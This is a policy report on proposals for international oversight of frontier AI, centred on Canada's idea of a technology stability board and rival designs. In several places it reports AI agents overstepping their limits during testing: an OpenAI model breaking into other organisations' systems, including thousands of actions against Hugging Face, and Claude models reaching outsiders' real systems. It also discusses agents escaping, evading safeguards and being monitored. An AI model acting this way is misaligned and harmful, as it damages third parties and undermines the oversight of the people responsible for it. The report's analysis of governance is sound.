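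The idea of convening states when a model reaches a capability threshold differs most from the FSB. For example, governments might agree that a model crosses a threshold when it can attack a well-defended network without expert help. If testers found such a model, the institution would convene its members to decide whether to warn hospitals, ask for a delay or do nothing. The leaders did not suggest giving that meeting any powers. It would also happen only if somebody reported the result, and the company might be the only one to know, as OpenAI was when its internal research model began breaking into other people's systems.

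### Who did not sign?

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India, Italy and South Korea had not signed the statement when it was released, though they could still do so. Of the four countries that Carney had placed at the forefront of AI the day before, only Canada signed. Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries to sign. Five of the G20's 19 member countries signed: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey. The EU is also a G20 member, but von der Leyen's signature did not commit France or Italy.

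Absence from the September statement did not necessarily mean refusal. The American government opposed the whole idea of global governance, but France took the subject to the Security Council two days later. In November, France signed the Paris declaration on AI safety, whose other government signatories had all signed the September statement. The declaration's text, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, lists that statement among the efforts that had laid the groundwork for cooperation. France therefore probably had no strong objection to the statement, and may have preferred to lead its own initiative.

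The Paris declaration divides the work much as the FSB does. Its signatories committed to work on common evaluations and to compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise and then oversee. These standards would apply throughout a model's life, which should include the months when only its developer is using it. The signatories also want a public repository for testing tools and results, and see a role for the international network of AI safety institutes in making results comparable. The declaration is more practical than the September statement, but far fewer governments signed it.

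### The Security Council meeting

The Security Council is the only UN body that can order countries to act, although the United States, China and the three other permanent members can each veto its decisions. France held the presidency in September and called a meeting for the 23rd on AI and international security. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI gives more people access to expertise they could use in cyberattacks or to make biological and chemical weapons, which would bring AI within the Council's remit. The Council had discussed AI before, but had never focused specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems.

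The speakers included Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Hugging Face, represented by Clément Delangue, was the victim of the summer's best-known incident. The company had counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached outsiders' real systems during similar tests.

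In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said the agents had done things that would be crimes if a person did them. He named three global threats: catastrophic misuse (for example, by terrorists), the concentration of power, and loss of control. He also rejected the companies' claim that the race with their rivals kept them from slowing down, and said they could.

Bengio wanted governments to license frontier AI, as they license medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants. A developer would have to carry liability insurance and show independent experts that a system was safe both to train and to release. He also asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting them. These were presumably his own views, because the UN panel he co-chairs does not make recommendations.

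Licensing would go well beyond anything Carney or Solomon is known to have proposed. A regulator would need the power to refuse permission. An institution like the FSB lacks that power, but it could write the conditions that national regulators apply. Insurance might be easier to introduce, and the shared reporting that Bengio asked for would help insurers price it.

Sam Altman also said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure could share threats. These proposals are close to what a technology stability board might do, and they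 fit OpenAI's account of Altman's suggestion at Évian in June. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him saying that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to verify what models can do, and common standards for testing, misuse and loss of control, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The ban would have the best chance of winning support from both Washington and Beijing, since neither wants terrorists to have such weapons, but it would not address an agent that escapes while a company is testing it.

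The governments at the meeting disagreed about what to do next. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared AI to the dawn of the atomic age and said the international community had to regulate it. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, warned that hesitating now could lead to catastrophe later. The American and Chinese representatives repeated their governments' opposing positions on global governance.

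The meeting is not known to have produced a Council decision. It was a briefing, where members listen and give speeches but do not normally vote, and the United States could have vetoed a binding resolution anyway. Altman and Amodei, who each head a frontier company, did go on record in front of governments as wanting international standards. Other governments can now hold them to that if their companies later resist a particular standard.

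### What can the UN's own bodies do?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in 2025, publishes an annual report and shorter briefs, such as the one on the Hugging Face incident. Its mandate excludes military AI. The panel cannot demand a company's records, inspect its offices or tell a government what to do, so it would have much more trouble assessing a company that disclosed nothing than it had assessing OpenAI.

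The Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance so that governments could discuss policy with one another and with companies, researchers and campaigners. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, with 170 countries taking part, and is due to meet again in May 2027. Its advantage over a board modelled on the FSB is that almost every country can take part. But it cannot impose rules, and it has no laboratory or inspectors.

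The two bodies are also poorly connected. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, complained that scientists and diplomats were working separately. The panel had presented its first assessment in Geneva, but its evidence had no formal channel into the negotiations. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora wanted the UN to create one before the next meeting. They also asked for a common baseline of safety rules drawn from existing agreements, and a fund to help poorer countries attend.

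The FSB connects evidence to policy more directly, because the officials who hear about weaknesses in the financial system also decide on the response. Carney's board could do the same without duplicating the panel, by using the panel's assessments and giving officials a deadline to reply. This would require few resources and leave the science to a body whose members more countries helped choose.

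### The Barbados summit

Before the General Assembly's September debate, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality. On 23 November, at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados, he called for a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight.

Guterres wanted countries to use comparable evaluations and common terms and to learn from serious incidents, while keeping different national approaches, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence*. These aims are compatible with a Financial Stability Board for AI. But he also said countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it and needed the capacity to test whether systems work safely in local conditions. A UN-supported network had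 27 centres to help with this, and he had proposed a global fund.

Barbados was a fitting place to say so. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, became well known for the 2022 Bridgetown Initiative, a campaign to make international finance work better for countries vulnerable to climate disasters. Small states have a similar complaint about AI, since an escaped AI agent could break into a Barbadian hospital's computers as easily as an Australian government website.

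A close copy of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) would not give small states much of a voice. Barbados takes part only through the FSB's regional group for the Americas, without a vote. A board led by Carney's four leading AI countries would leave small states with even less influence. They might then feel little commitment to its rules, as developing countries felt little commitment to the Financial Stability Forum's rules.

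There is still a good argument for a small board. Most of the hard decisions would concern a handful of companies in a few countries, and a body of 190 governments could take years to agree on a single test. Small states also need prompt warning when an agent enters their systems, and help removing it, more urgently than they need a vote. A board could promise both to every country while leaving technical standards to a smaller group.

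Countries could also share seats. At the International Monetary Fund, Canada shares one with Ireland, Barbados and several other Caribbean countries, and a Canadian usually holds it. The same arrangement on an AI board would give small states a formal say without adding dozens of seats. They would still depend on a larger partner to argue for them, and might want the seat to rotate.

Carney has accepted part of this argument in writing. The September statement calls for countries in all regions to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation, but does not promise them a vote. It also warns against widening the gap in access to AI's benefits.

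### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain did not sign the September statement at its launch, but it may have the best opportunity to turn the idea into an institution. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, told the Security Council that AI's leaders were right to say the world could not leave safety to them. He said Britain would make controlling AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards.

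Miliband is not quoted on Carney's board, and governments can write standards without creating one. But AI changes so quickly that somebody would have to keep revising the standards, and a permanent body would be an obvious way to do that. Britain also has a precedent, since the G20 leaders agreed to create the FSB at their London summit in 2009. However, the G20 works by consensus, and the United States, which is a member, opposes a new body for AI even though it wanted the FSB in 2009.

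Norway could help Britain work with the countries that signed in September. The two governments agreed on 12 November to cooperate more closely on AI security and international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Norway will also chair Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027 and plans to make frontier AI safety its main priority, as Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reported. Ministers from the region share Carney's worry about dependence and adopted a joint statement on relying too heavily on a few digital providers.

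If the United States blocked a board in the G20, Britain and the September signatories could start one outside it. They would have Britain's testing institute, the Commission's legal powers and members on several continents, but would still need American companies to cooperate voluntarily.

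## How does the proposal compare with other designs for overseeing AI?

Carney's board was one of several competing proposals in 2026. The heads of the leading AI companies wanted an American standards body, and three of the companies began planning one of their own. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, pointed to nuclear non-proliferation in June. An academic proposal from 2023 would certify whole countries and use trade to enforce the certification. These designs differ in who belongs, who tests the models, whether the rules are binding, how compliance is checked and what happens to violators.

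### An American standards body

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) polices American stockbrokers. It is a private non-profit, funded by its members' fees, that writes and enforces rules, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses brokers and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). The law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a firm that FINRA expels loses that business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

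On 14 July, Demis Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a similar body for frontier AI. The industry would pay for most of it, because testers and computing power are expensive. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold on them would count as "frontier-class", whatever country it came from and whether or not people could download it. Smaller models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

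Companies would at first share frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company could apparently share a model just a week before launch. The body would test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for attempts to deceive people or get around safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with tests related to national security. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the companies if the danger became serious enough.

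In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis called June's restrictions on Anthropic's models "a bit of a wake-up call". Carney had responded to the restrictions by asking for more suppliers, whereas Hassabis wanted Washington to have a better procedure than a sudden directive. Hassabis's plan would help Canadians by making another sudden directive less likely, but Washington would still decide whether to restrict models.

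Sam Altman, Elon Musk and David Sacks all praised the idea. Two months later, Sacks accused Anthropic and OpenAI of angling for regulatory capture. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Bloomberg reported three days after Hassabis published his plan that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal. The new body would have been overseen by the SEC. The SEC has no particular expertise in AI, but it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulator, as Kahn (2026) explained in *A FINRA for AI?*.

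The main objection is that a regulator will go easy on the companies that fund it. Kahn found some evidence of this at FINRA. A former head of enforcement there said its fines were so low that some large brokers found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year that FINRA had the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that handle securities cases, so it isn't neutral, but it based its count on public records of complaints and disciplinary cases.

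To limit industry influence, Hassabis proposes a board on which independent experts hold the majority. He also wants the body to develop its own secret tests, so that companies cannot train their models to pass them. Government regulators can also be too close to an industry. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve a new type of airliner before it carries passengers, let Boeing employees do much of the safety work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Amodei nevertheless prefers an agency like the FAA that could block model releases from the agency's first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

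Independent directors would help, but a fixed date for making the tests compulsory would probably help more. A company can stop working with a voluntary tester that annoys it, so the tester has a reason to be lenient. Kahn reported that Yoshua Bengio understood the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary tests but said that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory ones.

Compulsory tests before release would still miss models that companies use only internally, such as the main model in the Hugging Face incident. They would also miss military models, because a government that builds one for its own army does not need access to the American market, as Kahn noted. Foreign regulators might rely on the American results, as many do with American decisions on medicines, but would have no say in how the Americans reached them.

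### The companies' own standards body

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei's essay of 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information reported that the body was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and was due to launch by early 2027.

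The companies had wanted federal oversight, but by then a draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang helped stall the order. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of The Information's report.

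The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for how companies report incidents, specify how they should keep their existing promises, and certify auditors. It had not decided whether to test models itself or leave that to CAISI, the American government's testing body. Its standards would be voluntary, according to now財經's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*. Meta and many developers of downloadable models were not expected to be part of the first round of evaluations.

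FINRA is effective because a broker cannot leave it and keep trading with the public. Without a law behind this body, an AI company that disliked a finding could leave and release its model anyway. Without government oversight, a coordinated slowdown could also violate American antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. In 1975 the Supreme Court let stock exchanges fix brokers' commissions because the SEC supervised the rates, but AI companies could not use that argument for a body that no agency supervises.

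Some people in the industry worried that the authority would shut out competitors, especially developers of downloadable models, according to 李. The companies can reply that they want government rules as well as private ones. A week before OpenAI confirmed the plan, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do. A voluntary body could at least have test methods ready for Congress to adopt, but it could also give Congress an excuse to do nothing. One person who had worked with an earlier industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new institution. It would be fair to suspect the same of a technology stability board.

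### A treaty like the one on nuclear weapons

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to work towards disarmament. Every other member promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology, such as power stations.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that second promise by keeping accounts of nuclear material. A country declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors then weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras. The agency estimates that about eight kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a bomb, so inspectors have a definite quantity to work with. If the accounts don't add up, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council,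 which can impose sanctions.

The treaty has worked better than many people expected in the 1960s, when President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might soon have nuclear weapons. Nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Iraq joined but ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors fully uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then agreed on stronger inspection rights, which each country can choose to accept.

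Inspectors for an AI treaty would need something to count, and advanced chips are the best candidate. Developers train frontier models on enormous numbers of them, in buildings that use as much electricity as a city, and very few companies can make the chips. Inspectors could compare the manufacturers' sales records with the chips they find in each data centre. They would find it harder to tell what the chips were being used for, since a data centre running a model for customers looks much like one training a dangerous model. The finished model is harder still to control because anyone who steals it can copy it in minutes, which is impossible with plutonium.

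Critics also point out that treaties take time. The UN General Assembly called for a non-proliferation agreement in 1961, and the treaty took effect nine years later. At that pace, an AI treaty started in 2026 would take effect in 2035. Governments can move faster, as they did with the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and allowed its members to tighten the limits without ratifying a new treaty each time. An AI treaty could set the inspectors' rights and leave the technical thresholds to a committee.

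Better inspection requires engineering as well as diplomacy. In 2025 Harack, Trager and other researchers examined how countries could verify agreements on AI, assuming that governments would want to cheat and try to hide it. They found several methods that could work for some agreements, though many still needed development. A treaty on large data centres is therefore conceivable, but nobody could have enforced one with the tools available in 2026.

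The nuclear bargain would also suit Canada poorly. If AI oversight copied it exactly, the United States and China would keep frontier AI, while other countries would give it up in exchange for access to the safe uses. Carney complained in June about this kind of dependence on someone else's permission. Altman's proposed international forum is close to such a bargain. He wants the United States to lead the forum, which would make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

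Canada has also been the supplier when such a promise was broken. In the 1950s it gave India a research reactor for peaceful use, and India used that reactor to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974.

### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country would have to show that its regulators held AI developers to international standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods that had AI from an uncertified country anywhere in their supply chain, and could also refuse to sell advanced chips to uncertified countries.

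Trager and colleagues borrowed parts of their design from existing organisations, including the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Stan Karanasios, an Australian professor of information systems, also suggested ICAO and the IAEA as models in September, according to Human Resources Director's *Global AI governance body needed to address growing risks, expert says* (2026). ICAO writes safety standards for aviation and audits each country's aviation regulator. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, but its members can bar one from their airports.

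For example, in May 2021 the American FAA found that Mexico's regulator did not meet ICAO standards. Mexican airlines could continue their existing flights to the United States but could not add any until September 2023, when Mexico's regulator passed. The restriction applied to every Mexican airline, including well-run ones, so all of them had a reason to press their government for a better regulator. AI companies might do the same if they lost foreign customers because their national regulator was weak.

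The Financial Action Task Force, another of the models, is closer to what Carney has in mind. The G7 set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Like the FSB, it relies on soft law and peer review. It also publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere are more suspicious of customers from those countries. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in an IMF working paper, estimated that money flowing into a country falls by an average of 7.6% of its national income when the country is listed. Soft law can therefore harm a country's economy, provided that outsiders act on the institution's findings.

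The list also shows why poorer countries distrust this kind of scheme. Most of the countries on it have been developing ones, which have fewer officials to write the laws and fewer seats on the body that sets the standards. South Africa is a member of that body but still took more than two and a half years to get off the list. Under a similar scheme for AI, a country with no AI industry could lose export markets because it could not afford a regulator.

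Certification doesn't have to work that way. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined, but it gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay for it. Every member of the UN eventually joined. An AI organisation could likewise ask very little of a country where nobody trains frontier models, perhaps only a law against training them without a licence.

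A more serious weakness is that trade penalties work best against the countries that matter least to the problem. If the United States, which buys most of Canada's exports, refused to seek a certificate, Canada would have to ban US goods made with American AI, and few governments would survive the retaliation. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether an engineer had used an uncertified model to design a car door. The ban would be easier to apply to AI services, and easier still to government purchases, where the buyer can ask the supplier which models it used.

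### Limits on capability

In November the companies moved from testing models to asking how fast the models' abilities should grow. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits based on a measure called perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would need adequate safeguards before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

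Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a passage one word at a time (in practice, one word or piece of a word) and records the probability that the model had assigned to each word that actually came next. For a passage of $N$ words with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_N$:

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N)^{-1/N}$$

Better models have lower perplexity. If a model gave four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. The model's average uncertainty was the same as if it had given four possible words equal probability each time.

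This is the nearest thing yet to a capital ratio for AI. Testers in different countries could calculate it the same way from the same text, and a developer could do so during training, long before release. But it is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is. After models learn to predict text, developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at breaking into computers without improving its perplexity. In Anthropic's reply of 4 December, Jared Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

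Amodei (2026) addressed his proposals to legislators in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same day as Altman and Brockman's proposals. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counts five principles in them: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the access of employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing more generally. Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make models more capable.

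Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed Amodei's essay but thought it relied too little on other countries. In his view, making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Forecasters at Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days, because its rivals were still working. If Lifland is right about the time needed, pacing requires an international agreement.

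A technology stability board could keep the test passages secret, so that developers could not train their models on them, and have national institutes run the tests. Its members could agree on who qualifies as an independent evaluator. They could also agree on a series of capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each one, much as banks must hold more capital when they move up a band. An evaluator inside a company could easily check whether it followed a simple rule like Anthropic's 14-day wait, and national regulators could report the results to the board.

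The board would have more trouble with the limits themselves. If it needed consensus to set or raise a limit, any one member could block the decision, and blocking an increase would hold up every developer in the world. A country that secretly broke a limit could gain a lasting lead, so members would want much stronger proof of compliance than the FSB's peer reviews provide. The board could run the measurements and host the negotiations, but a limit that held back the United States and China for years would need a treaty with inspectors.

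### Which designs compete with the board?

The table describes Carney's board as if it copied the FSB, because he has not settled these points. It describes an AI treaty as if it copied the nuclear one.

| Design | Who belongs | Who tests | Do the rules bind? | How is compliance checked? | What happens to a violator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology stability board | Governments and regulators | National institutes or the board | Only where national law adopts them | Peer review of countries | Public criticism, and any penalty in national law |
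| Hassabis's standards body | Frontier developers, under US oversight | The body, with federal agencies | Voluntary at first, later compulsory in the US market | Tests before release | Loses the US market once the tests are compulsory |
| Companies' standards authority | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and perhaps others | Outside testers, possibly the authority | No | Certified auditors | Not announced |
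| AI treaty | Countries that ratify it | International inspectors | Yes, under international law | Inspection of chips and data centres | Referral to the Security Council |
| Country certification | Certified countries | National regulators | Through members' trade laws | Audits of national regulators | Loses trade and access to chips |

Hassabis's body would do a national job, so it is only partly a rival to Carney's. No US regulator has the power to demand a frontier model, but a compulsory version of this body would. It could then represent the United States on the board or advise whoever did. Finance already has such an arrangement. FINRA is an affiliate of the international organisation of securities regulators, which belongs to the FSB. Hassabis called his plan a starting point for shared international standards.

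The companies' authority could also work alongside the board, supplying test methods and incident reports. It competes with the board mainly because it could set standards first. If it publishes them in early 2027, while governments are still discussing who should belong to the board, understaffed regulators may adopt the companies' rules before the board can agree on its own.

Country certification would be a useful addition to the board's work. The board could begin with peer reviews and later publish a list of countries with weak oversight, as the Financial Action Task Force does. A treaty would compete with the board for diplomats' time but probably wouldn't take over its work. The IAEA had existed for 13 years when the non-proliferation treaty took effect and gave it the job of checking members' promises. A board that already had staff, contacts and agreed tests could take on a similar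 job under a later AI treaty.

Altman's forum is the closest rival, since it would also set international standards and assess risks. The UN's bodies and China's new organisation also seek a role in this work, but neither has the backing of the main American developers. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* urged governments to take up the companies' offer on their own terms. If Washington adopted the forum, Carney would have little reason to insist on a separate board, because a Canadian seat in a forum that included the United States would be worth more than the chair of a board without it. He reportedly told the executives at Évian that the United States could lead.

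## What has Canada done to bring the board about?

In the eleven weeks after Carney's call, his government raised AI safety with the G20, the G7 and China, and won written support for international cooperation in general. As far as published reports show, no other government promised to join a technology stability board, pay for one or help draft its charter.

Evan Solomon did much of the early work. BNN Bloomberg reported that he discussed AI safety with G20 counterparts on Friday 18 September 2026 and the board with G7 counterparts the following Tuesday. He may have waited to raise the board until the G7 talks because the G7 is smaller and friendlier, and because the United States, as G20 president that year, had a large say in the G20's agenda. But the report is only a few sentences long and may have left the board out of its account of Friday's talks. BNN Bloomberg named no minister who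 backed the idea.

Canada was badly placed to push for the board through the G7 or the G20. It chaired the G7 in 2025, the year before Carney's call, and the leaders' statement on AI that year was mostly about prosperity. In 2027 the United States takes over the G7 presidency and Britain the G20 presidency, so Canada needs one of them to put the board on an agenda. Britain is much more likely to do so.

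On 23 September, reporters in Ottawa asked Solomon whether Canada was taking a leadership role. He had said that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners", but he answered by pointing to domestic legislation, including proposed regulations on AI chatbots, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). He claimed a "very leading" role in one area, citing the $150 million Canada was investing in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI.

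Governments that want to found an institution usually say so more openly. Solomon may have had good reasons for modesty, since Canada was in a trade war with the United States, and at the UN the day before, Trump had rejected global control of AI. Other governments might also join more readily if the board did not look like a Canadian project. But someone has to draft a charter and invite the first members, and no one had publicly taken on that job.

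### The money for LawZero

Solomon had announced the investment in Bengio's work a week earlier in Montreal. BNN Bloomberg reported that Canada and Germany would together put up to $300 million into LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, so Canada's share appears to be half.

LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio hopes it could supervise other models. For example, before an agent ran a command on a company's network, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the command would do harm, and block it if the chance was too high. The supervisor would have to be more honest than the agent and good enough at computing to understand what the agent was doing. Nobody has yet shown that a system can meet both requirements at the frontier of AI capability.

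If the research succeeds, a technology stability board could recommend the method to every member. In the meantime, the funding doesn't give Canada access to an American company's unreleased models. The funding is three times the $50 million that the national strategy allocated to the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which would presumably do Canada's share of any testing for the board.

Germany is probably the best candidate for a first partner. Besides paying for LawZero, it signed the September statement on frontier AI and belongs to both the G7 and the G20. Carney had also named it the first partner in a Sovereign Technology Alliance for sharing AI research, talent, investment and infrastructure. But these arrangements are mostly about building AI, and reports of them don't mention a German view on the board.

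### Carney's meeting with Xi

Carney met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 17 November, near the end of a tour of four summits, according to The Canadian Press' *6 takeaways from Carney’s tour of Asia, Ireland* (2026). The meeting was his best opportunity to ask in person for China's support, which would matter a great deal to a board.

According to EconoTimes's summary of the Canadian readout, the two leaders recognised AI's potential and risks and supported safe, responsible development through international cooperation and dialogue. They would also strengthen cooperation on global AI governance. The readout did not name a body to coordinate this work or give a timetable.

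Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported even less. In *Xi says improvement, development of China-Canada relations right choice* (2026), it reported that Carney wanted closer cooperation in "trade, investment, new energy, agricultural products, artificial intelligence, tourism and other areas". The article presents AI as a business opportunity and does not mention its dangers. Xi asked for closer coordination to uphold the authority of the United Nations. He was speaking about world affairs in general, but his diplomats also want the UN to be the main channel for governing AI.

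The two governments' accounts probably differ because AI was a minor subject at a meeting about trade. The official announcement, *Prime Minister Carney advances Canada’s strategic partnership with China* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), led with new measures to expand trade. *Carney meets with Chinese President Xi in Shenzhen, China* (Robertson, 2026) reported an agreement to drop trade restrictions on more goods. The governments may also have written for different audiences, but China had no obvious reason to hide an interest in AI governance, since its ambassador had asked the Security Council for more of it in September.

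According to Canada, China's president still expressed support for stronger cooperation on governing AI. That could help Carney if he later invites China to join a board, and is more than he is on record as getting from Washington. But Beijing could keep this promise entirely through the UN or its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

### The Shenzhen speech

The next day Carney spoke at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. APEC's 21 members include the United States and China, the two powers that the board most needs. He called the absence of global governance "an enormous risk" and said it was "past time" to develop governance frameworks, according to the Guardian, which EconoTimes quoted.

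He listed dangers to the economy, biosecurity, democracy and human dignity. The list is broader than the September statement, which was about AI systems that get round safeguards and break into other people's computers. The list does not include loss of control, at least in the summaries by EconoTimes and Euronews, although an escaped agent could damage the economy.

Testing models before release, the job Solomon gave the board in September, would help with only some of these dangers. Testers can find out whether a model would be useful to someone trying to make a pathogen, but they can't find out in advance whether it will damage democracy, because that depends on how millions of people, parties and companies use it. For example, a model that can write persuasive text for a health campaign can do it equally well for a fraudulent campaign.

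Carney's own suggestions in Shenzhen fit his list better. He proposed that countries start by developing ways to monitor AI and sharing lessons from incidents. If several countries found networks of fake voters before an election, for instance, they could compare which models the organisers used and how the companies responded.

Carney's audience was receptive, at least officially. The day before he spoke, Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired APEC's senior officials that year, said members had reached an "important consensus" on AI and were focused on its safe deployment and responsible use, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). That consensus is likely to be very general, because APEC decides by consensus, its members include both the United States and China, and their commitments are voluntary.

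Solomon returned to the subject on 3 December at INCYBER Forum Canada, a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa. Karadeglija reported that he told reporters something needed to be set up "very quickly". His language was more urgent than in September, when he was reluctant to say that Canada was leading. No report of his remarks includes a deadline, a negotiating venue or the name of a country that had agreed to take part.

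| Date in 2026 | Step | Text | Partner | Money | Date for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 September | Funding for LawZero | None reported | Germany | Up to $300 million, for research | None reported |
| 18 September | Solomon raises AI safety with G20 countries | None reported | None named | None | None reported |
| By 22 September | Carney signs the statement on frontier AI | Asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution | 19 other countries and the European Commission | None | None |
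| 22 September | Solomon discusses the board with G7 countries | None reported | None named | None | None reported |
| 17 November | Carney meets Xi | Readout promising more cooperation on governance | China, in general terms | None | None |
| 18 November | Carney speaks at APEC | None reported | None named | None | None reported |
| 3 December | Solomon calls for quick action | None reported | None named | None | "Very quickly" |

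Canada's two steps specifically on the board, on 22 September and 3 December, produced nothing that other governments are known to have signed. It made more practical progress with two steps that left the board out, renewing its partnership with Britain's testing institute in October and signing the Paris declaration on common evaluations in November. A future board could build on both, but they could also convince other governments that a board is unnecessary.

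### What Canadian law requires

Canada nearly had a general AI law. In June 2022 Justin Trudeau's government introduced Bill C-27, which combined new privacy rules with an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The act would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" systems to assess and reduce the risks, and to tell the government if a system seriously harmed someone. The worst offences would have carried fines of up to $25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever was larger. In late 2023 the government proposed adding duties for the makers of general-purpose models.

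Opposition MPs and many researchers complained that the bill left its most important definitions to later regulations. A parliamentary committee was still reviewing it in January 2025 when Trudeau announced his resignation and the session of Parliament ended, so the bill lapsed.

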